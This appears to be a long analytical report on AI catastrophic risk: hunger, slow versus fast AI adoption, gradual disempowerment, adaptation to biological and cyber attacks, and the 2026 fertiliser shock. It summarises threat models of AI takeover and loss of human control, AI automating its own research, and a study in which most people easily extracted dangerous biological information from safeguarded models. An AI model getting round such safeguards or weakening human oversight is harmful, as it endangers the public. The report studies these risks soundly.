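If the other causes stayed at their 2025 levels, AI would have to be the main driver of acute hunger for more than 88 million people before it overtook extreme weather as the second-largest cause. That is about three times as many as all economic shocks accounted for in 2025.

The war in the Middle East has disrupted one of the world's main routes for energy and fertiliser. The UN agencies project that 510 to 520 million people will be chronically hungry in 2030, which is 7 to 17 million more than if the war had not happened. Chronic hunger is a different measure from acute food insecurity, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that AI would have to cause a far larger economic shock than this war has in order to cause mass hunger.

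The shock would also have to reach people who mostly don't do jobs that AI can do. Almost a third of the world's acutely hungry people live in Nigeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Sudan, where many families depend on farming, casual labour or aid. AI would have to affect them indirectly, for example by reducing the money that relatives abroad send home. Pakistan and Bangladesh, which are also among the ten countries with the largest food crises, may be more directly exposed because many people there sell programming and design work online.

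AI could cause hunger in poor countries sooner through aid cuts than through job losses there. WFP already lists growing demands at home among the reasons donor governments are under pressure to cut aid. If AI put many people in Europe or America out of work, governments there might cut aid further, and people in Yemen or South Sudan could lose food as a result.

AI could make hunger considerably worse without being recorded as a leading cause. The food crises report assigns each of its 47 countries one main driver, so if AI reduced aid to Sudan, the report would still count the additional hunger there under conflict.

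If AI causes people to lose income, the result is more likely to be widespread food insecurity than famine. All four places that WFP considered at risk of famine in the second half of 2026 (Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia and the Gaza Strip) were in active conflict, which can stop food from arriving even when someone is willing to pay for it. In a peaceful country with working markets, cash from a government or donor would solve much of the problem if it came quickly enough.

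WFP's draft plan names AI as an economic risk because global growth could slow, and people could lose their livelihoods, if investors and businesses lowered their expectations of how much AI will raise productivity. Hunger could therefore rise either because AI replaced too many workers or because it proved less useful than expected. For job losses to make AI a leading cause of hunger by 2030, they would have to spread within about four years from young office workers in rich countries to tens of millions of poor households elsewhere. Whether that happens depends largely on how quickly businesses adopt the technology.

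## Why large harms might come slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if it keeps improving quickly. An AI model has little effect until somebody builds a product from it, people learn to use the product and organisations reorganise their work around it. If this is right, AI is unlikely to eliminate enough jobs to cause mass hunger by 2030. But the argument does not cover deliberate attacks, and harm that builds slowly can still become catastrophic.

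### From a new model to a changed economy

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into products, adopting those products, and diffusion (the wider spread of a technology through society). The table follows the version in Narayanan's lecture *AI as Normal Technology*, which divides diffusion into early adoption and adaptation.

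| Stage | Example | How researchers measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Standard tests of ability | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
| Product development | A code editor with built-in AI | Trials of whether it helps people | A product has to be reliable as well as capable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
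| Adaptation | Services tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and customs have to change |

Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little by simply switching to it. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring, training and managing workers differently.

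AI is adopted even more slowly where mistakes can kill. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so in the tests it had partly relied on doctors' diagnoses. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to be cautious.

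The need for safety also slows the development of products that must learn from experience. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because each new version had to be safe enough for real roads.

This argument doesn't assume that AI will stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 model in 2025 was not evidence for their view, and that a breakthrough would not be evidence against it. Test scores therefore can't settle whether they are right. How much people use AI and what changes as a result are better evidence.

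### How quickly firms are adopting AI

American firms have been adopting AI fairly slowly. From December 2025 to early May 2026, between 17% and 20% of them used it, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August show the share rising from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, about six percentage points a year, half of American firms would be using AI by spring 2031.

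A straight-line projection of AI adoption may be too low, because adoption can speed up. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the adoption rate grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, before the Census Bureau changed its question. But firms do not expect a sudden jump. In the survey that ended in May 2026, between 20% and 23% expected to be using AI within six months. Firms' plans have been a reasonable guide so far. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that about 9% planned early in 2025 to be using AI within six months, and that actual use matched this by the end of June.

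Other surveys give much higher figures. The table includes one by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reported in @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), and one by Goldman Sachs, reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

| Who answered | What they reported | Share | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms (Census Bureau) | The firm uses AI in some part of its business | 18% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
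| US individuals | They use generative AI for work | 41% | November 2025 |
| Executives of US firms | The firm uses some kind of AI | 78% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| US small-business owners who had completed a Goldman Sachs programme | The business uses AI | 86% | August 2026 |

Part of the gap exists because most firms are small and large firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the Census figure of 18% rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

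The wording of the survey question matters at least as much. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. That month, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* put the share of firms that did, weighted by employment, at 11%. The new question asks about AI in any business function, such as marketing or accounting. The two figures are not exactly comparable, but most of the apparent jump from 11% to 32% must come from the change of question.

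Most firms that use AI do not seem to use it deeply. Only 15% of the small businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated it into their main operations. The National Bureau of Economic Research survey covered executives from about 6,000 firms in four countries. They used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% never used it. About nine in ten said it had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years. A loss of that size would hurt many families but is far too small to cause mass hunger.

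### Where uptake has been fast

Consumers have taken up AI much faster than firms. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised a popular chart showing that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, because growth then seemed to slow sharply, with about 200 million users a year later. The slowdown did not last, and by July 2026 nearly a billion people were using ChatGPT, according to Boaz Barak's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026).

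Still, the number of users is a poor guide to what they do with the product. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Most American doctors in one survey used AI, but this included having it transcribe their notes. Only about 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

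The slow view fits software less well. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic makes Claude, so it is not a typical employer, but the change took little more than a year.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. This roughly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because much of the gain disappears before it reaches customers, even where people adopt AI quickly.

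### Attackers do not have to wait

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly but worries that it is quickly becoming dangerous. In a reply published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in June 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan explained that their argument about safety does not rest on slow diffusion. They wrote that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

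Kapoor and Narayanan think the danger from misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, which is called the offence-defence balance. The balance can shift suddenly. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites before defences caught up, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI might cause another such period. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict AI models.

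Slow diffusion therefore delays some routes to a pandemic or mass hunger but not others.

| Route to catastrophe | Must organisations adopt AI first? | What else affects the timing |
|---|---|---|
| A deliberate pandemic | No | The attacker's laboratory skill, materials and equipment |
| A cyberattack on power or food companies | No | How well companies defend themselves and how fast they make repairs |
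| Failure of AI-written software in farm and food machinery | Yes | Whether people or other AI systems can fix it |
| Lost wages among people who buy their food | Yes | Savings, food prices and public support |
| Cuts in food aid | Only partly | Budgets and politics in donor countries |

The Census figures don't show that the risk of bioterrorism is low, because one person with a capable model and a laboratory could be dangerous even if no company used AI.

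Slow adoption could even help attackers. Defenders such as hospitals and power companies have to choose an AI tool, test it, pay for it and train their staff, while an attacker can start using a new model the day it comes out. But slow adoption also leaves fewer systems for an attacker to disrupt, and more equipment that staff can operate by hand, as Ukrainian power companies did in 2015.

Aid is a mixed case because governments can act on what they expect. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that expectations about AI could disrupt society before the technology does. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers withdraw their money because they believe a healthy bank will fail, and so cause it to fail. A donor government that feared mass unemployment at home might likewise cut food aid years before many of its citizens lost their jobs.

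### How a slow process could end in catastrophe

Some researchers think the slow route is the main danger. Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, is optimistic overall. But if the arrival of human-level AI goes badly, he thinks the most likely reason is a "hot mess", or "death by 1,000 cuts", in which many problems combine and no single one is to blame.

In one of his examples, people blame AI for job losses and turn against it. Companies build fewer data centres, so computing power becomes scarce and goes to the richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. In response, the US government restricts new models to AI companies and national security agencies, and China begins its own secret programme. Each country fears the other's hidden progress, until one believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

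*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. Most writing on AI risk describes a "decisive" route, such as a sudden takeover by a very powerful system. The paper adds an "accumulative" route, in which smaller harms weaken society over many years until a further shock causes a collapse.

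Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos and propaganda have destroyed public trust, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

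Gradual harm can therefore make acute harm worse. The cyberattack is the hazard, and the years before it have made people more vulnerable. A society with savings, working markets and trusted officials might have survived the same blackout, as Puerto Rico avoided famine in 2017 with outside help.

Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted life everywhere. The pandemic does show that disruption can spread quickly, but the world recovered, so it isn't evidence that such disruption could end humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor share her concern about accumulating harm but think such harm is unlikely to threaten humanity's survival.

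### Losing the power to buy necessities

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how a catastrophe could happen slowly, without a final attack. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, companies and states depend less on people. A government funded by taxes from AI companies, for example, has less reason to listen to its citizens.

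Competition would push companies to replace human staff and decision-makers with AI even if nobody wanted the result, because companies that refused would lose business to those that switched. Rich AI companies could then use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the shift harder to stop.

People could lose influence without becoming poorer, and they could become poorer even in a growing economy. Kulveit and colleagues note that American workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century. Suppose the economy produces 100, workers receive 60, and AI then cuts their share to 20%. If output doubled to 200, workers would receive only 40. If it tripled to 300, they would still receive 60, but their smaller share of the economy could give them less influence.

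| Size of the economy | Workers' share | Workers receive |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 60 |
| 200 | 20% | 40 |
| 300 | 20% | 60 |

If the economy doubles, workers lose a third of their income. If it triples, they earn as much as before but have much less economic power. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of influence without a loss of wealth "relative disempowerment".

They use "absolute disempowerment" to mean a future in which people struggle to meet basic needs. This could happen even with an income of 60 if AI companies bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials, making food more expensive. In Sen's terms, people's food entitlement would shrink while the economy boomed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses and then to people being unable to afford to survive.

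Shares in AI companies or a state income could protect people, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that citizens would lose the political power to demand such support just as they came to need it.

Early signs might be misleading. In a simplified economic model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before AI can do every task. Several years of rising wages would therefore not disprove their theory, which also makes it hard to test.

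None of these accounts predicts a catastrophe by 2030. Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040, Barak says his "2030" could equally be 2035 or 2040, and Kulveit and colleagues give no date. The harms that lead up to a catastrophe could start much sooner.

### Whether people would stop it

Jedlička thinks the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues are unlikely to unfold as described, because in them each harm makes the next one worse and hardly anyone fights back. In reality, people who lose their jobs may strike, protest or vote for new laws. Barak likewise expects that a democratic government would have to act if AI hurt most voters economically.

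Kulveit and colleagues reply that resistance gets harder as it becomes more necessary. Strikes lose their force when a company can replace the strikers with AI. Their argument seems more plausible for late in the process than for now, when companies and governments still depend heavily on people.

Voters in rich democracies may be able to protect themselves, but the people most at risk of hunger often have no vote in the countries that make AI or pay for food aid.

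A slow process also does not guarantee that people will use the time well. Barak points out that governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change. He worries that AI may be more like climate change, with harms that are spread out and politically disputed.

### Whether past technologies are a good guide

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor think electricity is the wrong comparison. Earlier machines mostly took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to more complex work. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may eventually do both. AI also reaches users through computers and phones they already own, whereas factories had to install motors and wiring to use electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new AI products reach people immediately, but they think this removes only one of several delays.

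Some critics also say that the 2025 essay's predictions are already failing. One prediction was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. The Forecasting Research Institute has found that language models beat the median member of the public but trail the best human forecasters by about 20%. If the trend continues, the models will match the best forecasters around mid-2027. The prediction has not failed yet, but it may soon be in doubt.

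Scott Alexander, a co-author of the rival forecast *AI 2027*, sees no reason to think that human forecasting is close to the best possible, since evolution never selected for it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people also forecast better as their tools and data improve, so AI should be compared with trained teams using simple software. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes their prediction harder to disprove.

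The essay made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is strong evidence that AI can outdo experts at persuasion in general, but weaker evidence against the prediction, because people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out. Persuading someone to hand over a password or help with an attack would be a better test.

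Narayanan and Kapoor say their whole argument is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. Even full automation of AI research would mainly speed up invention. Hospitals would still have to test new tools, and governments would still have to change their laws.

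### Evidence that would help decide

Over the next few years, the following observations would help to show which picture is closer to the truth.

| What to watch | Would favour the slow picture | Would favour the fast picture |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent working with AI | It remains a small share of working hours | It becomes a large share within two or three years |
| Hospitals, power companies and airlines | AI mostly takes notes and checks people's work | AI makes important decisions alone, with regulators' approval |
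| Software | Code grows much faster than finished products | Useful products grow as fast as code |
| Jobs | Losses stay concentrated among young people in a few occupations | Experienced workers in many occupations lose their jobs |
| AI research | People still set the goals and check the results | AI develops its successors with little human help |
| Attacks using AI | Defenders usually fix weaknesses first | Attackers repeatedly cause serious damage before defences improve |

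The last row could point to the fast picture while the first four point to the slow one. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about the economy if a major AI-assisted attack happened in 2028, and slow growth in office use would not show that such an attack was unlikely.

Tracking gradual disempowerment requires different measurements, such as workers' share of national income and the price of food compared with wages. It would also help to know how much governments rely on taxes from AI companies, and whether protests and elections still change how companies use AI.

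## How well societies adapt to sudden shocks

A biological or cyber attack could come long before AI transforms the economy, so slow adoption of AI would not protect people from it. The number of deaths would depend partly on how well governments, hospitals and households had prepared and how quickly they responded. The COVID-19 pandemic and the 2026 disruption to fuel and fertiliser supplies provide some evidence of how societies cope with sudden shocks.

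### From a capability to its impact

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI system to harm into five stages. Someone develops a capability, more people gain access to it (diffusion), and somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm. If the attempt succeeds, it causes an initial harm, such as a break-in to a power company's network, which leads to a wider impact, such as deaths or financial losses.

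AI companies can reduce risk by not building a capability or by limiting who can use it. Adaptation reduces the harm from a capability without changing the capability or who can use it. Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive, for instance through the threat of prison. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage when an attempt succeeds.

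Some researchers compare adapting to AI with climate policy, in which countries both cut emissions and prepare for the warming that happens anyway. They expect adaptation to become more important as models become cheaper to build. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing power in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. When many small organisations can train a capable model, governments will struggle to supervise them all. Restrictions can also hinder useful work, such as when a filter blocks questions about viruses from students and medical researchers.

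Societies often adapt to new dangers eventually. Speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths in Britain, and smoking declined. But societies took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood. To adapt well, a society has to identify a risk, choose a response, put it into practice and check whether it works. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean the capacity to keep doing this.

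### A biological attack, stage by stage

Bernardi and colleagues illustrate their framework with election manipulation, cyberterrorism and a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. The framework also fits the kind of biological attack that Righetti modelled.

| Stage | What happens | What could reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can coach people through laboratory work | The company leaves dangerous material out of the training data |
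| Diffusion | More people gain access to the model | The company releases it to trusted users first |
| Use | Someone uses it to try to make a virus | Avoidance: suppliers check their customers and DNA orders |
| Initial harm | The virus infects the first people | Defence: the authorities discover the attempt and stop it |
| Impact | The virus causes an epidemic | Remedy: contact tracing, quarantine, medical stockpiles and sick pay |

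Whether a measure counts as a defence or a remedy depends on which event is treated as the initial harm. Quarantine is a remedy if that harm is the first infection, but a defence if it is an established epidemic.

The effects of measures at different stages multiply. Righetti's model gives about 14,000 expected deaths a year if attackers get coaching from AI and nobody adds safeguards. Suppose avoidance halved the number of capable attempts, defence halved the chance that an attempt led to an epidemic, and remedy halved the deaths in an epidemic. Expected deaths would fall to an eighth, or about 1,750 a year, even though each measure alone would only halve them.

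These halvings are only an illustration. Righetti based his estimate of deaths on past epidemics, so it already reflects the quarantines and treatments used in them. Only better preparation than in the past would lower it. The measures could also fail together. For example, a government that has lost the public's trust may struggle both to get early reports of an outbreak and to persuade people to quarantine.

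### How long the adaptation buffer lasts

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears in a leading model and when it becomes widely available. One way to estimate it is to measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, because a company cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated this gap at about four months.

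The usable buffer may be shorter. Defenders can't prepare for a capability until they know about it, and a company may discover it weeks before telling anyone. If a closed model's safeguards are weak, the buffer may end the day the model is released. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, nearly nine in ten participants had little difficulty getting potentially dangerous biological information from models with safeguards. Thieves could also shorten the buffer by stealing a model. Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed model theft up to December 2025, but they warn that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

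The time before an attack could also be longer than the buffer, because an attacker still has to plan and carry out the attack. The four-month figure measures models' overall ability, so the gap in virology or hacking could be different.

Many of the measures that would protect people take much longer than four months.

| Measure | Example | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency law | Britain's Coronavirus Act, March 2020 | Six days in Parliament |
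| Ordinary law | The European Union's AI Act | More than three years from proposal to entry into force, and longer for most of its rules to apply |
| Stronger security at power companies | A US rule requiring them to watch for intruders inside their networks | About two and a half years to write and approve, then three to five years to comply |
| New grid equipment | Large transformers | Roughly two to four years for delivery in the mid-2020s, longer than the 12 to 24 months that Moersdorf and colleagues gave |

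Four months is therefore long enough to pass an emergency law, fix a known software flaw or rehearse an existing plan, but too short to replace old equipment or build a skilled workforce.

However, governments can prepare before a capability appears. Backup power, spare transformers and stocks of protective equipment are useful against many threats, so a country can start on them years in advance. Bernardi and colleagues also suggest using early signs of new capabilities, such as the amount of computing power companies devote to training models.

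### How quickly people responded to COVID-19

Few governments had ever changed daily life as much, or as quickly, as they did in response to COVID-19. The World Health Organization (WHO) learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 December 2019. China closed off the city on 23 January, and by early April governments had ordered or advised about half the world's population to stay at home.

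Many people changed their behaviour during the Covid-19 pandemic without waiting for an order. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone records to compare visits to American businesses in neighbouring areas with different rules. Visits fell by about 60%, but legal restrictions explained only seven percentage points of the fall. Most people stayed away because they feared infection.

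Even so, the WHO estimates that 14.9 million more people than normal died in 2020 and 2021, nearly three times the number of COVID-19 deaths that countries reported for those years. This figure includes people who died because hospitals were overwhelmed. It is about 150 times this report's threshold for a catastrophe.

The response to Covid-19 probably saved many lives. In March 2020 researchers at Imperial College London estimated that the virus would kill 40 million people that year if nobody did anything to slow it. Comparing that estimate with the actual death toll overstates what official policy achieved, because frightened people would have avoided one another anyway. Vaccines also reduced deaths from 2021 onwards. Still, the large gap between the estimate and the actual toll suggests that adaptation can prevent many deaths even when millions of people die.

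Modelling cited by Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry suggests that locking down one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave, nearly half the total. The government already knew about the virus, so the delay came from deciding what to do. More warning of an AI-assisted attack would help only if officials were ready to act on it.

Adapting to the COVID-19 pandemic was harder for some people than for others. An accountant could often work from home, but a nurse or street vendor could not. The World Bank estimated that the pandemic pushed about 70 million more people into extreme poverty in 2020. Death rates also differed widely between rich and poor.

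COVID-19 may have been easier for societies to adapt to than a future pandemic would be, since it killed a small share of the people it infected and most essential workers kept going to work. With a much deadlier virus, people would probably isolate themselves faster, but essential workers might stay at home too.

### The fuel and fertiliser shock of 2026

War broke out between Iran and the United States and its allies on 28 February 2026, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz largely stopped. This affected fertiliser supplies as well as oil. Almost a third of world trade in urea, the most widely used nitrogen fertiliser, normally passes through the strait, as does almost half of world trade in sulphur, which factories use to make phosphate fertiliser. These figures are from the S&P Global Institute, as reported in EnterpriseAM's *Stranded fertilizer and costly diesel could cut global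 harvests in 2027* (2026).

Fertiliser prices rose quickly, and by April they were at their highest since October 2022, according to the World Bank's *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies*. The increase was much smaller than those of 2021 and 2022, but grain was cheaper this time, so farmers could afford less fertiliser. Arab News' *Fertilizer costs to climb 30% as shipping disruptions strain global farming* reports that grain prices had fallen to their lowest level relative to urea prices since records began in 1960.

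Urea, a nitrogen fertiliser, then became cheaper. The International Food Policy Research Institute's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026) found in September that nitrogen fertiliser was returning to pre-war prices although the strait was still closed. Phosphate stayed expensive because sulphur was scarce. Diammonium phosphate, a common phosphate fertiliser, cost $802.50 a tonne after nine months, up 28% since the end of 2025, according to Yeni Şafak's *Fertilizer supply crisis deepens amid Hormuz blockade* (2026).

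Suppliers, buyers and farmers adapted to the shortage. Suppliers elsewhere sent fertiliser over longer routes, and a producer in Oman with a port outside the strait kept exporting. In May a state-run Indian company secured more than 1.3 million tonnes of diammonium phosphate. Farmers in Egypt moved towards summer crops that need little nitrogen, and others used less fertiliser.

Some governments protected their own farmers at other countries' expense. *How fertilizer policies could exacerbate Hormuz price shocks*, by Arita, Wang and Glauber, models the effects of decisions by exporting countries outside the Gulf. Export restrictions keep fertiliser cheaper at home but further reduce the supply on the world market. Subsidies help a country's farmers keep buying, which raises the price for everyone else. IFPRI reports that export restrictions did make the price increases worse.

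| What people did | Who benefited | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted fertiliser exports | Farmers in the exporting country | Farmers in countries that import fertiliser |
| Subsidised fertiliser | Farmers who received the subsidy | Taxpayers, and buyers abroad who faced higher prices |
| Used longer shipping routes | Countries that could pay for the extra freight | Farmers, and probably people who buy their crops |
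| Used less fertiliser | Farmers, who saved money at first | Farmers and consumers, if harvests shrink |

Some severe local shortages don't show up in world averages. Four of Bangladesh's five urea factories had shut since March because they could not get enough natural gas. In Egypt, the price of a 50-kilogram sack of urea rose from about 270 Egyptian pounds to more than 1,500. The world price rose far less, so local supply or changes in government support probably explain much of the increase.

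Food prices have risen much less than the price of Egyptian urea. *World food prices extend monthly fall in November* (2026) reports that the world food price index of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) was 5.4% higher in November 2026 than a year earlier, but still 17.6% below its March 2022 peak. If local prices rose by 5.4%, a household that spends half its income on food would lose 2.7% of its purchasing power, while one that spends a tenth would lose about 0.5%.

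Grain stocks are one reason for the modest increase. The FAO expects the 2026 cereal harvest to be 1.7% smaller than the previous year's but stocks to reach a record 979.9 million tonnes, according to Habertürk's *Küresel gıda fiyatları kasımda üst üste ikinci ay geriledi*. Those stocks would last the world about four months at current rates of use.

Nobody yet knows how many people the shock has made hungry, because the latest annual counts cover 2025 and the UN agencies' estimate of the war's effect is a projection for 2030. In *The Iran war's impacts on global fertilizer markets and food production*, Hebebrand, Glauber and colleagues (2026) consider the most vulnerable countries to be those in Africa and South Asia that depend on Gulf fertiliser and gas.

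The main effect on harvests may come in 2027, because using less fertiliser now reduces the next crop. The FAO (2026) reports that expensive fertiliser and fuel are already discouraging wheat planting. A strong El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that causes droughts and floods, could damage the same harvests. Rice is a particular concern because its price rose by 4.8% in November. In TNOnline's *Índice da FAO de preços de alimentos recua 1,3% em novembro* (2026), FAO chief economist Máximo Torero warns against complacency and says cereal markets remain highly vulnerable to new shocks.

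So far, trade and stockpiles have prevented a worldwide food crisis, but both depend on infrastructure that a large cyberattack might disable. In past shocks, fertiliser buyers could still phone another supplier, pay by bank transfer and find a ship. In a long power failure across several countries, they might not be able to do any of these things.

### Whether to restrict AI or prepare for its misuse

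Derek Thompson argues that AI models can develop abilities that even their developers did not expect, and that this "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" to stop companies from selling AI products that are too dangerous.

In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure extraordinary if it acts on harm that has not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They think a measure needs stronger justification the more of these features it has. They complain that Thompson does not specify which restrictions he wants.

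Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that strict controls would work. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because making them requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable bottleneck. They think publicly available models are at most a few months behind the leaders, so a government trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps research. In the 1990s the US government tried to control encryption software because criminals might use it. It later relaxed those rules, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

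Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, and their main example is computer security. For years, free tools have found software flaws on a scale that no human could match. Attackers could use these tools too, but defenders had better access to their own systems and used the tools to fix flaws first. Kapoor and Narayanan want schools, hospitals and power grids to get similar help with AI. Against biological attacks, they recommend better checks on DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts look for gaps in these protections.

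The comparison with software is weaker for biology. A company can often fix a flaw in a program within days and send the fix to millions of computers, but nothing protects millions of people from a new virus as quickly. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Deaths in an epidemic are also irreversible, while a society can recover from a computer attack that costs billions of dollars.

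In Righetti's model, AI coaching raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%. On these rough figures, a restriction that delayed the increase by four months would avoid 0.3 percentage points of risk once, while better preparation that halved the chance of an attempt becoming an epidemic would avoid about 0.5 percentage points every year. Preparation would therefore reduce risk more in the long run if it worked that well, but no one has shown that it would. A delay could also make preparation more effective by giving people time to finish it.

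Adapting to AI is compatible with limiting its capabilities. Bernardi and colleagues recommend both, including releasing new models in stages so that society has more time to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders a head start.

The biggest weakness in Kapoor and Narayanan's case, which they admit, is that governments have done little to build resilience. They call the policy record "underwhelming" and blame it partly on the number of people who have to cooperate. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to work together, and thousands of hospitals and local authorities have to act. Restricting a few AI companies is simpler because a president can sometimes do it alone. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that continued neglect of resilience may force governments into harsher and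 less effective restrictions later.

Others object to the word "resilience". Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* that technology companies have used it when arguing against regulation. The word can imply that AI's effects are inevitable and that the public must adjust to them. A hospital that buys new security software because of a risk an AI company created is paying part of that company's costs.

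### Measuring how prepared a country is

Bengio and colleagues judge current efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are still at an early stage. There is little evidence on how well most measures work against risks from AI, and many of the examples, such as quarantine and offline backups, come from disasters unrelated to AI.

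Spending on resilience is also small compared with investment in AI. Britain's AI Security Institute offered grants worth up to £4 million in total for protecting society's systems. Private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but this covers other causes as well as resilience. Bengio and colleagues say spending is low partly because the benefits are spread across society. A company that pays for better disease monitoring protects everyone, including competitors that paid nothing.

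Some researchers want governments to act sooner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, says that preparing for AI-enabled terrorism may be particularly crucial "in the coming months", a period about as long as the adaptation buffer.

A country needs to know where it is weak before it can decide what to improve. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring three things. The table gives examples for biological and cyber attacks.

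| What to measure | Biological attacks | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability: conditions that make harm worse | Hospital beds and the population's health | Dependence on digital services |
| Coping capacity: the ability to respond at once | Emergency plans and medical stockpiles | Security specialists and how quickly organisations install fixes |
| Adaptive capacity: longer-term preparation | Checks on DNA orders and disease monitoring | Training and security standards for power and water companies |

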